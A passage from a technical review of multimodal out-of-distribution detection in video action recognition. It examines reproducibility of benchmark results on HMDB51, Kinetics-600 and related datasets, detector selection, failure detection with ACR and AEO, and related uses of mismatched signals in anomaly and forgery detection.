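| HMDB51 | HAC | 21.4% | 14.8 ± 1.3% |
| HMDB51 | EPIC-Kitchens | 3.2% | 6.3 ± 7.0% |
| HMDB51 | Average | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Kinetics-600 | HMDB51 | 53.9% | 54.0 ± 2.4% |
| Kinetics-600 | UCF101 | 45.6% | 52.6 ± 1.5% |
| Kinetics-600 | HAC | 49.1% | 46.6 ± 2.4% |
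| Kinetics-600 | EPIC-Kitchens | 39.9% | 30.5 ± 0.5% |
| Kinetics-600 | Average | 47.1% | 45.9% |

With HMDB51 as ID, the average hardly moved because two large increases and decreases cancelled out. The seed alone probably doesn't explain the jump from 7.2% to 19.3%. A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, and the true value could be about six times as large, or 1.2 points, but that would still be small next to a change of 12 points.

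Something else in the set-up must have differed, perhaps the pretraining. Li and colleagues report starting from Kinetics-600 weights, while the Bonn group used Kinetics-400. But this wouldn't explain why UCF101 and HAC became easier after the retraining.

The Bonn group's comparison with published results includes only detectors based on classifier output. Results for detectors that use features changed more. With Kinetics-600 as ID and UCF101 as OOD, DPU's published FPR95 was 20.83% with kNN and 16.86% with ViM, but the retrained networks gave 57.7% and 59.2%. DPU's most striking published gains are therefore among those that did not repeat. On the other three OOD datasets, ViM's results changed by about 4 points at most.

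The retraining also affects how the Doorenbos detector compares with earlier work. Here is the average FPR95 in each group of tests:

| Tests | ViM on DPU, published | ViM on DPU, retrained | Doorenbos detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Near-OOD | 42.0% | 44.8% | 43.1% |
| Far-OOD, HMDB51 as ID | 8.3% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Far-OOD, Kinetics-600 as ID | 38.5% | 48.3% | 39.7% |

On the same retrained networks, the Doorenbos detector does better than ViM in all three groups. But ViM's published averages are lower, and therefore better, than either detector's averages on those networks, so the claim to the best results on MultiOOD holds only if we set aside DPU's published figures.

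### How much of A2D's gain remains

The Bonn group did not retrain networks with ordinary training, so outside HMDB51 the evidence that A2D improves on it still relies on one ordinary run per dataset. The next table compares the FPR95 of those runs with that of A2D and NP-Mix before and after retraining.

| Dataset and detector | Ordinary, one run | A2D and NP-Mix, published | A2D and NP-Mix, retrained |
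|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HMDB51, kNN | 42.92% | 33.77% | 36.5 ± 2.2% |
| HMDB51, ViM | 36.82% | 34.64% | 36.2 ± 0.8% |
| UCF101, kNN | 15.63% | 12.04% | 12.7 ± 0.4% |
| UCF101, ViM | 12.52% | 4.56% | 7.0 ± 0.9% |
| Kinetics-600, kNN | 68.67% | 66.81% | 64.0 ± 0.2% |
| Kinetics-600, ViM | 68.77% | 63.67% | 63.2 ± 3.3% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, kNN | 75.93% | 71.27% | 75.8 ± 2.3% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, ViM | 77.05% | 67.72% | 71.5 ± 2.8% |

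Each detector retains roughly 70% of the published gain, averaged over the four datasets. The gain almost disappears for ViM on HMDB51 and kNN on EPIC-Kitchens, while on Kinetics-600 the retrained networks did slightly better than the published one.

Gains normally shrink somewhat when researchers choose settings by their results, because a setting that wins partly by luck with one seed tends to do worse with others. This is hard to avoid with MultiOOD, which has no separate unknown classes for tuning. Li and colleagues chose DPU's main disagreement weight for each dataset by grid search, with values ranging from 0.2 on Kinetics-600 to 3.2 on EPIC-Kitchens. They don't say which clips they used to compare the candidate values.

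### Which rankings survive

The methods differ little in the retrained Near-OOD results. The figures are FPR95 in percent, again with standard deviations over three runs.

| Training and detector | HMDB51 | UCF101 | Kinetics-600 | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A2D, GEN (MSP on UCF101) | 38.4 ± 3.4 | 8.0 ± 1.8 | 61.2 ± 2.9 | 70.0 ± 4.9 |
| A2D, kNN | 36.5 ± 2.2 | 12.7 ± 0.4 | 64.0 ± 0.2 | 75.8 ± 2.3 |
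| A2D, ViM | 36.2 ± 0.8 | 7.0 ± 0.9 | 63.2 ± 3.3 | 71.5 ± 2.8 |
| DPU, MSP | 35.9 ± 2.4 | 10.0 ± 4.6 | 63.4 ± 0.2 | 70.7 ± 2.1 |
| DPU, kNN | 35.4 ± 3.3 | 10.6 ± 1.8 | 66.6 ± 1.1 | 76.0 ± 3.7 |
| DPU, ViM | 34.9 ± 2.2 | 7.8 ± 0.5 | 63.8 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 1.8 |

If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over three runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√((s₁² + s₂²)/3).

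With ViM on HMDB51, DPU leads A2D by 1.3 points, but the standard error is also about 1.3, so the lead could easily be due to chance. There are eight such comparisons using kNN and ViM across the four datasets, and only one gap is clearly more than twice its standard error. That gap is A2D's 2.6-point lead over DPU with kNN on Kinetics-600.

The published ranking of DPU above A2D therefore did not hold in the Near-OOD tests. With the best detector based on classifier output, DPU's average was 1.2 points better than A2D's in the published results but 0.6 points worse after retraining. DPU was also designed partly to improve accuracy on known actions. Its published accuracy was higher than A2D's on all four datasets, but after retraining A2D was ahead on HMDB51 (91.1% compared with 90.8%) and EPIC-Kitchens (72.5% compared with 71.6%), and the two were level on the others.

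DPU's lead is more consistent in the Far-OOD tests with HMDB51 as ID. Doorenbos and colleagues report results for the best detector of each of three types on four unknown datasets, and DPU has the lower FPR95 in 11 of the 12 comparisons. One of the clearest differences is for Mahalanobis on UCF101, where FPR95 fell from 31.6 ± 2.0% to 24.5 ± 1.3% with DPU. All 12 comparisons use the same three networks per method, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments.

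The Doorenbos detector has its clearest lead with Kinetics-600 as ID and UCF101 as OOD, where it beats GEN on DPU networks by 15 points, over nine times the standard error. On HMDB51 and HAC its leads are 4.1 and 2.4 points, less than twice the standard error, and on EPIC-Kitchens kNN does better. The small leads could still be real, because both detectors scored the same networks and one might win by a little in every run. Checking this would require the difference in each run, which can't be worked out from the published standard deviations.

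The limited size of a test set adds sampling error, which repeating a run with different seeds does not reveal. For an FPR95 of 70% measured on 536 clips, as on EPIC-Kitchens, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/536), or about 2 points. A new sample of similar clips could shift the result by that much even with the same network.

### Why some datasets are so much harder

In the Near-OOD table, FPR95 varies by at most 6 points between methods on the same dataset, but by more than 60 points between datasets. UCF101 is nearly solved, whereas under every variant of A2D and DPU, FPR95 stays between 61% and 67% on Kinetics-600 and between 70% and 76% on EPIC-Kitchens. Ranking clips at random would give an FPR95 of 95%.

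Dong and colleagues found that Far-OOD results were generally better with HMDB51 as ID than with Kinetics-600, and noted that image detectors also do better on datasets with fewer classes. The Near-OOD results do not follow this pattern. EPIC-Kitchens is the hardest dataset even though it has only four known classes, and UCF101, with 50, is easier than HMDB51, with 25.

Accuracy on known actions fits the order of difficulty much better, as it did in the ordinary networks. This may be because FPR95 is measured at a threshold that accepts 95% of known clips. On EPIC-Kitchens, the retrained A2D network mislabels 27.5% of the known clips. Even if the 5% that are rejected are all mislabelled, the detector still accepts the other 22.5%, which is 82% of the mislabelled clips. Any unknown clip that looks as familiar as these will also be accepted. On UCF101, the network mislabels only 0.3% of the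 known clips, so the threshold could reject every mislabelled clip.

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the same network can detect clips from some unknown datasets much less reliably than clips from others. DPU networks trained on 229 Kinetics-600 classes had an FPR95 of 24.5% with kNN when the unknown clips came from EPIC-Kitchens, and 58.5% when they came from HMDB51. The known classes and the accuracy were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the unknown clips. HMDB51 clips resemble Kinetics-600 much more than the kitchen footage does.

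Similarity between known and unknown classes probably also makes the EPIC-Kitchens Near-OOD test hard, and overlap with the pretraining data may make UCF101 unusually easy. To separate these explanations, researchers could train separate networks on 25, 50 and 129 of the known Kinetics-600 classes and test each on the same unknown clips. If FPR95 hardly changed, the number of classes would matter little.

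### The best detector changes with the dataset

Which detector works best also depends on the dataset. This table uses the ordinary networks from the MultiOOD paper. The last column averages FPR95 over the four Near-OOD and eight Far-OOD tests with video and flow.

| Detector | HMDB51 | UCF101 | EPIC-Kitchens | Kinetics-600 | All 12 tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 44.66% | 22.14% | 76.31% | 64.08% | 48.7% |
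| GEN | 43.79% | 23.79% | 76.87% | 69.03% | 47.3% |
| Energy | 43.36% | 22.52% | 76.68% | 68.75% | 48.2% |
| kNN | 42.92% | 15.63% | 75.93% | 68.67% | 44.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 40.31% | 12.14% | 98.69% | 93.51% | 57.7% |
| ViM | 36.82% | 12.52% | 77.05% | 68.77% | 42.3% |
| ASH | 53.59% | 32.14% | 76.87% | 69.24% | 51.9% |

A different detector does best on each of the four Near-OOD datasets. Some of this is noise, since kNN's lead over MSP on EPIC-Kitchens is only two clips. But part of the pattern also appears in the retrained networks. Under both A2D and DPU, ViM does best on HMDB51 and UCF101, and a score based on class probabilities does best on the two harder datasets.

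Mahalanobis's results vary between datasets far more than chance could explain. In Dong and colleagues' Far-OOD tests, its average FPR95 was 21.84% with HMDB51 as ID, the second best of the ten methods tested, but 89.97% with Kinetics-600 as ID, the worst of the ten. A large number of classes can't be the only cause, because Mahalanobis also fails on EPIC-Kitchens with four classes.

The feature distance in the Doorenbos detector is a variant of Mahalanobis with one centre for all known clips. On the Kinetics-600 Near-OOD split, it had an FPR95 of 71.6%, compared with 89.27% for the ordinary Mahalanobis detector on DPU's published network. The features therefore contain some useful information that the ordinary detector loses.

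Even on HMDB51, Mahalanobis succeeds only with some encoders. When Dong and colleagues tested it with I3D and TSN encoders, its FPR95 on the HMDB51 Near-OOD split was 60.13%, again the worst of the ten detectors.

### Predicting the best detector with M3OOD

A developer with a new dataset usually has no labelled unknown clips, and so can't find the best detector by testing. *M3OOD* (August 2025) presents a selector that predicts it from past results, in three steps:

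1. Collect the AUROC of nine detectors on a set of past tests, each pairing known training data with a mixture of known and unknown clips.
2. Describe each test with SlowFast features of its video and flow, and with simpler measurements such as clip length, colourfulness, the density of edges, and the speed and direction of movement.
3. Train XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict each detector's performance from this description. For a new dataset, choose the detector with the highest prediction.

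The selector requires no labels for the new dataset, but the dataset description it uses includes the test clips. To use it, a developer would need a sample of the clips the system will process, including some that show unknown actions.

The evaluation covers the 12 MultiOOD tests in three rounds. In one round, the selector learns from seven tests and chooses detectors for the HMDB51 Near-OOD test and the four Far-OOD tests with HMDB51 as ID. The seven training tests also include HMDB51 clips, as unknown data for Kinetics-600, so the test datasets are not entirely new to the selector. The other two rounds have the same overlap.

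The selector had the best average rank among 11 methods for choosing a detector. It did significantly better than always using MSP (p = 0.001) or the detector with the best average on past tests (p = 0.031). It was not significantly better than ALORS (p = 0.125), an older recommendation method, or ARGOSMART (p = 0.0625), which uses the detector that did best on the most similar past dataset. There were only 12 tests, and the methods probably often chose the same detector, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

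The published performance table also seems to contain errors. With Kinetics-600 as ID and HMDB51 as OOD, it lists an AUROC of 78.84% for Mahalanobis, but Dong and colleagues measured 56.24% for Mahalanobis on this test and 78.84% for kNN. Several other Far-OOD rows match the MultiOOD results for a different detector, and some entries match the results for DPU networks. If the selector learned from these figures, its rankings for eight of the 12 tests are unreliable.

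In the MultiOOD results for ordinary training, always using ViM gives an average FPR95 of 42.3%. A perfect selector, which picks the best of the nine detectors for each test, would lower this only to 39.0%, although we know only in hindsight that ViM is the best single choice. Avoiding Mahalanobis on datasets where it performs poorly matters much more than this gain of about 3 points.

*M3OOD* also presents the selector as a way to save computing time. The selector takes about 27 minutes on HMDB51, compared with about 80 minutes to train the network. But developers have to train the network whichever detector they choose, and they can then run all nine detectors on it. They lack the labelled unknown clips needed to compare the results.

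Results for the best detector on each test are also optimistic, because the researchers chose that detector after seeing the test results. In practice, a selector would have to choose a detector before seeing those results.

### What an independent test would need

Most of this research comes from overlapping groups. Hao Dong and Yue Zhao co-wrote both MultiOOD and DPU. Dong also co-wrote the Feature Mixing paper, and Zhao co-wrote *M3OOD* and *Secure On-Device Video OOD Detection Without Backpropagation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a cloud system that generates classifier weights for devices too weak to train their own. The paper uses the same five datasets, and its simulation of real-world use consists of Far-OOD tests on them.

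The Bonn group shares no authors with these papers, but it used the same datasets, SlowFast encoders and released training code. Its retraining is a good check on the effect of random seeds, but it can't show whether the results depend on the MultiOOD class splits or on something peculiar to SlowFast.

To test the results independently, researchers would use new footage, several random class splits, and encoders that had not trained on the unknown classes. They would reserve some unknown classes for tuning and fix the detector before looking at the test results. They would also include ordinary training in every repeat and write the scoring code from scratch, so that any mistake in the existing code did not carry over.

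Three seeds are too few to reliably detect the differences now in dispute. If FPR95 has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, detecting a true 2-point difference with 80% probability takes about 35 runs of each method, while six or seven are enough for a 5-point difference. *M3OOD* reports training times of about 80 minutes on HMDB51 and just under 7 hours on Kinetics-600. At that speed, training two methods 35 times each would take about 4 days on HMDB51 and 19 days on Kinetics-600.

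## Disagreement on familiar inputs: errors, new conditions and damaged signals

Disagreement on a known action can be a sign of a mistake, even with the best possible classifier. Suppose that "draw sword" and "dribble" are the only two actions and are equally common. Video and flow each point to the right one 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With one modality, the classifier's confidence is always 90%. With both, its confidence rises to 98.8% on the 82% of clips where the modalities agree, but falls to 50% on the 18% where they disagree.

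The classifier gets half of the contradictory clips wrong, and these errors make up 9% of all clips. On another 1%, both modalities point to the wrong action. The modalities therefore disagree on 90% of the errors but only 10% of the correct predictions, and all of these clips are familiar.

### Misread clips of known actions

Real networks show a related pattern. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, a CVPR 2026 paper that introduces a training method called ACR, compares the confidence (top probability) of the fused head with that of each single-modality head. It uses the term "confidence degradation" for cases where the fused head is less confident than at least one single-modality head. This happened more often on misclassified clips of known actions than on correctly classified ones. The difference was 52.4% on HAC, 32.4% on HMDB51, 23.1% on EPIC-Kitchens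 and 22.0% on Kinetics-600, though the paper does not specify whether these are percentage points.

Disagreement can cause confidence degradation. Suppose there are three classes, and the video head gives "draw sword" a logit of 4 while the flow head gives "dribble" a logit of 4, with 0 for everything else. Each head is 96% confident. If the fused head adds the logits, its confidence is only 50%. But degradation can also occur when the heads agree, if the fused head is less confident than they are.

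Low fused confidence probably explains part of the pattern. Without the new loss, the fused head's average confidence on HMDB51 was 0.95 for correct predictions and 0.80 for wrong ones, and a lower fused confidence is easier for another head to exceed. Testing whether degradation adds information would require comparing right and wrong predictions with equal fused confidence.

The heads' confidences may also be on different scales. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, show that training each branch to predict the right class does not put the branches' uncertainties on a common scale. With softmax, for example, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give 79% confidence, while 4, 0 and 0 give 96%, although both rank the classes the same way. A head with generally larger logits could exceed the fused confidence on many clips for this reason alone.

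The ACR paper calls degradation theoretically inconsistent because additional modalities cannot increase uncertainty about the label. That theorem applies to uncertainty averaged over all inputs. In the two-action example, using both modalities lowers the classifier's average uncertainty, but its confidence rightly drops from 90% to 50% on the contradictory clips.

MultiOOD's measurements do not show whether the video and flow predictions disagree more on unknown actions than on misclassified clips of known actions. On HMDB51, the average L1 distance between the two predictions was 0.63 for known clips and 1.42 for unknown ones, and the network misclassified about 11% of the known clips. The published averages would be the same if the misclassified clips also averaged 1.42 and the correctly classified ones averaged 0.54, so they are consistent with equal disagreement on errors and unknown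 actions.

### How ACR trains on known clips

ACR adds a penalty whenever a single-modality head is more confident than the fused head. With two modalities, it is

½ [max(0, c₁ − c) + max(0, c₂ − c)],

where c is the fused confidence and c₁ and c₂ are those of the single-modality heads. If video has 95%, flow 60% and the fused head 70%, the penalty is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125. The network can reduce it by raising the fused confidence or lowering the video head's. When the fused prediction is wrong, cross-entropy discourages the former, so the network tends to make the video head less confident.

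The measured confidences fit this explanation. On HMDB51, the penalty reduced the fused head's average confidence on wrong predictions from 0.80 to 0.63, and the video head's from 0.77 to 0.46. The fused head's average confidence on correct predictions rose from 0.95 to 0.96.

ACR also makes artificial failures by swapping a block of 32 to 256 neighbouring features between the modalities of one clip. The training label is split between the correct class and an extra "outlier" class, in proportion to the size of the block. For a "draw sword" clip, swapping 64 features gives a label of 75% "draw sword" and 25% "outlier". The network drops the extra class at test time.

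The two sets of features being swapped come from the same clip and show the same action, and the network predicts the same class before and after the swap 99.2% of the time. According to the paper, this swapping imitates conflict between modalities, but pairing the video of one action with the flow of another would test conflict more directly.

### A2D helps less with errors than with new classes

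Failure detection aims to separate correct predictions on known classes from wrong ones. Here, FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the correct ones. The table gives FPR95 for networks that use video and flow.

| Training and score | HMDB51 | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | Kinetics-600 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, Energy | 58.68% | 78.95% | 58.97% | 76.58% |
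| Ordinary, MSP | 52.07% | 76.84% | 66.67% | 61.29% |
| A2D | 47.01% | 76.72% | 57.14% | 59.79% |
| ACR, MSP | 41.96% | 71.58% | 39.39% | 55.89% |

ACR has the lowest FPR95 on all four datasets, but some of the counts are small. The HAC percentages are consistent with 26 of 39 errors being accepted for ordinary training with MSP, and 13 of 33 for ACR. The networks also make different errors, so they are tested on different sets of wrong predictions.

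A2D, which trains the heads to differ on wrong classes, lowers FPR95 by 5 points on HMDB51 and 10 on HAC, but by at most 1.5 on the other two datasets. On HAC, it does worse than ordinary training with MSP in every combination of modalities that includes audio. With video and audio, it reduces accuracy from 88.07% to 82.57% and raises FPR95 from 57.69% to 60.53%. These figures are consistent with the detector accepting 15 of 26 errors under ordinary training and 23 of 38 under A2D.

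ACR also detects unknown classes well, although its loss does not reward disagreement. With HMDB51 as ID and the energy score, its average FPR95 over four unknown datasets was 17.99%, compared with 22.72% for A2D with NP-Mix and 29.73% for ordinary training. Training the heads to favour different classes is therefore not the only way to lower FPR95. On EPIC-Kitchens clips, however, A2D with NP-Mix did better than ACR, with an FPR95 of 6.96% compared with 8.32%.

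In another test, the ACR paper mixed HMDB51 clips with unknown actions from HAC and treated both the unknown actions and misclassified known actions as clips to reject. FPR95 was 39.35% for MSP, 29.90% for A2D and 20.47% for ACR. Mixup, which does not compare modalities, scored 24.92%, better than A2D.

ACR's detector uses only the fused head's top probability. These experiments do not test confidence degradation itself as a score, and training with ACR penalises the gap that such a score would measure.

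### Known actions under new conditions

Unknown actions and unfamiliar conditions can occur together. Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025) built tests for this in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization*. In one, a network trains on clips from one kitchen and is tested on the same actions in another kitchen, mixed with unknown actions from HAC. In another, it trains on clips of humans, animals or cartoon figures and is tested on one of the other two groups, with kitchen clips as the unknown data.

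New conditions can make known actions look less familiar than unknown ones. A video-and-audio network trained on clips of humans was tested on known actions performed by cartoon figures and unknown actions from kitchen clips. Using maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the confidence score, it had an AUROC of only 22.49%, which means that in about 78% of pairs of one cartoon clip and one kitchen clip, it was more confident about the kitchen clip.

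The method in the paper, adaptive entropy-aware optimisation (AEO), adjusts the network during testing, without labels. For each clip, it computes a weight from the normalised entropy H of the fused prediction, which runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for equal probabilities:

W = tanh(4(H − 0.8)).

The weight is zero at H = 0.8. An uncertain clip with H = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.54, and a confident one with H = 0.3 gets −0.96. When the weight is positive, training increases both the uncertainty of the predictions and the L1 distance between the single-modality heads, and when it is negative, training decreases both.

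AEO therefore uses the fused entropy, not disagreement, to choose which clips to treat as unknown, and then creates disagreement on those clips. If the network is uncertain about a known action in an unfamiliar kitchen, AEO makes its heads' predictions disagree on that clip too. The final detection score is MSP.

| Test with video and audio | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New kitchen | 50.01% → 50.93% | 79.12% → 48.65% | 65.94% → 85.58% |
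| New kind of actor | 56.36% → 59.53% | 78.24% → 66.75% | 56.68% → 72.50% |
| Damaged Kinetics clips | 52.96% → 63.88% | 76.70% → 54.13% | 64.84% → 82.22% |

Each cell shows the result without adaptation and then with AEO. The third test severely damages both known and unknown clips, for example with frost on the video and traffic noise on the audio.

The disagreement term contributes little to these gains. On HAC, adapting only the fused entropy gave an FPR95 of 67.58%, and adding the disagreement term lowered it to 67.48%. When the method also included a term that adjusts the entropy of each single-modality head, adding disagreement lowered FPR95 from 67.41% to 66.75%. Dong, Chatzi and Fink conclude that the two terms complement each other, but together they lower FPR95 by less than 1 percentage point.

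The standard test also uses batches in which half the clips are unknown. In one HAC experiment, Dong, Chatzi and Fink varied this share and measured a combined score for accuracy and detection. When half the clips were unknown, AEO scored 65.26 and the best alternative scored 57.76. With 20% unknown, AEO's lead was much smaller, at 53.78 to 53.28. The published tests don't go below 20%, but unknown actions could be much rarer in practice.

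### Noisy, missing and mismatched signals

In *Smoothing the Shift*, Guo and Jin (2025) use "OOD" only for damaged signals, and every clip still shows a known class. A "weak OOD" clip has noise in one modality, while a "strong OOD" clip has noise in several or is missing a modality.

| Damage to a video-and-audio network's input | Kinetics50 accuracy | VGGSound accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Video damaged | 60.2% | 56.1% |
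| Audio damaged | 69.6% | 25.0% |
| Both damaged | 30.8% | 9.4% |
| Video missing | 27.9% | 28.0% |
| Audio missing | 44.5% | 18.9% |

These results are for the highest level of damage, before any adaptation. Kinetics50 depends mainly on video and VGGSound mainly on audio, so damaged audio matters much more on VGGSound. A fixed threshold for disagreement would not account for this difference.

Guo and Jin's method, SuMi, tries to reduce differences between modalities. It includes a loss that pulls each modality's prediction towards the average of the other modality's prediction and the fused one. For strong OOD clips, they apply this loss only during the first half of adaptation, because sharing information between damaged modalities can be harmful. On strong OOD clips from Kinetics50, SuMi raised average accuracy from 30.0% to 33.4%. In a Kinetics50 test where half the clips were strong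 OOD, adding the loss to the rest of the method raised accuracy from 51.2% to 52.0%, so SuMi's gains come mostly from its other parts.

Noise does not always produce a confident conflict. Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, distinguish noisy signals, which tend to give uncertain predictions, from misaligned ones, which can give confident predictions of different classes. They measure conflict as

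½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| × (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂),

where p and q are the two predictions and u₁ and u₂ their uncertainties, from 0 to 1. Suppose half the L1 distance is 0.6. If the uncertainties are 0.1 for video and 0.9 for a noisy microphone, conflict is only 0.054. If both are 0.1, it is 0.486. This measure could therefore ignore many broken microphones that plain L1 distance would flag. But it cannot distinguish an unknown action from a mismatched soundtrack if both produce confident, conflicting predictions.

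Xu and colleagues tested their method on known HMDB actions, using one set of features for shape and another for motion. They added noise to some test examples and replaced one set of features in others with features from another class. The method's accuracy fell from 90.84% on normal examples to 70.84% on this test.

They also argue that combining conflicting predictions should increase uncertainty. But their formula combines two uncertainties as 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂), regardless of which classes the predictions favour. If both uncertainties are 0.1, the result is 0.1 whether the predictions agree or conflict. In *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise methods of this type for underestimating uncertainty when predictions conflict.

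Duan and colleagues give a signal less weight if it is uncertain or conflicts with the others. They measure conflict as the signal's average dissimilarity to the other signals. With two signals, both get the same value, so the measure cannot identify the faulty one. With three, if video and flow make identical predictions and audio favours an entirely different class, audio gets a conflict of 1 and the others 0.5, which suggests that the audio is at fault. But a faulty camera could cause the same error in both video and flow, and correct audio would then get less weight than either.

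### How many alarms are really new actions?

In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 clips show unknown actions. An alarm based on disagreement between modalities flags 80% of those 50 clips, and also 5% of the clips that show known actions and come from working sensors.

| Clips | Number | Alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unknown actions | 50 | 40 |
| Misread known actions | 1,000 | 300 |
| Correctly recognised known actions | 8,800 | 190 |
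| Known actions with a broken microphone | 150 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 620 |

Unknown actions trigger 40 of the 620 alarms, or 6.5%. Catching all 50 unknown actions would raise this share to 7.9%, while eliminating every alarm on misread actions would raise it to 12.5%. Reducing false alarms therefore matters more here than catching the remaining 10 unknown actions.

If half the test clips were unknown, 93% of alarms would be correct at the same alarm rates. FPR95 and AUROC would not change.

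The alarm is much more useful for catching wrong predictions. Suppose the network also misread 60 of the 90 broken-microphone clips that triggered the alarm. Any label the network gives an unknown action is also wrong, so 400 of the 620 alarms, or 65%, would be for clips with wrong predictions. The alarm would still miss 700 of the 1,000 misread actions with working sensors.

### Trusting a prediction or recognising a new class

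The cause of disagreement may not matter if the purpose is to decide whether to trust a prediction. A person can review the clip in each case, whether the action is new, the network has misclassified it or the microphone has failed. Some clips with correct predictions will also go to review, which may be acceptable.

Disagreement between modalities is not enough to show that a clip belongs to a new class. A developer might collect clips on which the modalities disagree to train an additional class, but misread known actions and clips from broken sensors would contaminate that collection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors based on uncertainty wrongly equate high uncertainty with being OOD. They find that larger models and scores that combine features with logits do not solve this problem. A detector that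 treats disagreement as proof of a new class makes a similar mistake.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes separate scores and thresholds for deciding whether the class is known and whether the prediction is correct. For example, Energy could be used for the first decision and MSP for the second. The ACR results support using different scores, since Energy had a higher FPR95 than MSP for detecting errors on three of the four datasets. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) distinguishes both decisions from a further question, how reproducible the detector's verdict is.

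When a system that uses video, flow and audio raises an alarm, one way to investigate would be to run the system again without the audio. If video and flow then both predict "draw sword" with high confidence, a broken microphone or unrelated soundtrack becomes a more likely explanation. However, an unknown action that looks and moves like drawing a sword would produce the same result.

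## Whether the signal carries over to other tasks and sensors

Researchers have also used mismatches between signals to find forged speech, unfamiliar objects on the road and abnormal events in surveillance footage. The methods differ by field. Some predict one signal from another, and others combine two signals in a network without comparing them. These results bear on the disagreement hypothesis only if the mismatch resembles disagreement between the predictions of a video head and a flow head.

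### Appearance and motion in surveillance footage

Video anomaly detection finds the frames in which something abnormal happens, such as a cyclist riding on a footpath. Nguyen and Meunier (2019), in *Anomaly Detection in Video Sequence with Appearance-Motion Correspondence*, trained a network on normal footage to reconstruct each frame and to predict optical flow from that frame alone. If everyone in the training footage walks, the network predicts walking-pace flow for a person on the path. The cyclist's measured flow is faster than predicted, and this difference raises the anomaly score.

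The method needs no classes, but it assumes that a scene's appearance largely determines its motion. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed camera above a footpath, but in a kitchen, "put" and "take" can look the same in a single frame and have opposite flow. The prediction error could then be large even though both actions are familiar.

*A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) describes optical flow as one of the most widely used inputs, but warns of more false alarms when the camera is on a moving vehicle, because the background moves too. The head-mounted camera in EPIC-Kitchens could cause false alarms for the same reason.

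In a more recent system, the network learns for itself which motions suit which scenes. Won, Park and Jung (2026), in *HICA*, average a video's features over time to represent the scene, and use changes between neighbouring frames to represent motion. Both come from the same image encoder, without optical flow. A small network turns them into a compatibility score c between 0 and 1, which adjusts an ordinary anomaly score s:

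s × (1 + λ(1 − c)).

With λ = 1, a frame with s = 0.4 rises to 0.44 if the motion suits the scene (c = 0.9) and to 0.76 if it does not (c = 0.1). A frame with s = 0 stays at 0 whatever the compatibility, so a mismatch can only strengthen an existing alarm.

| Dataset | Measure | Earlier method (AnomalyCLIP) | HICA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| UCF-Crime | AUROC | 86.36% | 87.42% |
| ShanghaiTech | AUROC | 98.07% | 98.52% |
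| XD-Violence | Average precision | 78.51% | 80.39% |

The gains are small and may not come from the mismatch score. HICA also adds a module that groups similar parts of a video, and Won and colleagues did not test either module without the other. The training loss also does not define compatibility. The labels record only whether a video contains an anomaly and, if so, which type, so c can reflect any pattern that helps predict those labels.

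The results for individual types of anomaly are mixed. On UCF-Crime, HICA recognised six of the 13 types better than AnomalyCLIP and seven worse. On XD-Violence, average precision across the types fell from 49.41% to 48.57%. Won and colleagues attribute this mainly to abuse, shooting and fighting, where the action itself matters more than the setting.

This task also differs from OOD detection in what counts as unusual. HICA's training videos include labelled examples of burglary, assault and the other types, so these are known classes. Many anomalies in surveillance footage are ordinary actions in the wrong place, such as skateboarding in the ShanghaiTech dataset. In the sword clip, by contrast, the action is unknown but may look compatible with its setting, a gym.

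### Unknown actions in long videos

MultiOOD uses short clips that each show one action. *Uncertainty-Guided Appearance-Motion Association Network for Out-of-Distribution Action Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and Genest, 2024) considers longer videos in which the system also has to find when each action starts and ends. One branch of the network processes the appearance of objects, another processes their motion, and an attention module combines the two.

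The main example is high jump and long jump. The jumping motion is similar, but one scene contains a bar and the other a sandpit. If high jump is known and long jump unknown, the motion alone may suggest "high jump" while the sandpit suggests something else. A detector could use that conflict as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

Their detector does not. It scores the combined features by how much evidence they provide about an action:

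u = 2/(α + β),

where α − 1 is the evidence for the action and β − 1 the evidence against it. With no evidence, u is 1. With 9 units for and none against, it is 2/11 = 0.18. With 9 units for and 9 against, it falls to 0.10. The system flags an action as unknown when u is above 0.6, so strong but contradictory evidence would make it less likely to raise an alarm.

Fang and colleagues trained on some of the classes in THUMOS14 and drew unknown actions from the remaining classes and from a second dataset, ActivityNet1.3. Their method's false-alarm rate, a measure similar to FPR95, was 69.43% on THUMOS14 and 62.35% on ActivityNet1.3, compared with 70.80% and 62.54% for the best earlier method. They call these margins significant, but the differences are 1.4 and 0.2 points, and they don't report variation between runs.

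Removing the module that combines appearance and motion lowered AUROC on THUMOS14 from 80.25% to 74.08%. Combining the two therefore seems useful for finding unknown actions. As with the fused networks in MultiOOD, this gain does not require measuring whether appearance and motion disagree.

### Forged speech and a shortcut in the data

Forgery detection offers a more direct use of mismatch, because lip movements and speech should follow each other closely. Feng, Chen and Owens (2023), in *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection*, trained a detector only on genuine videos. It works in three steps:

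1. A network compares the frames with the sound and produces features that describe how well they are synchronised at each moment.
2. A second model learns how these features normally develop over the course of a video.
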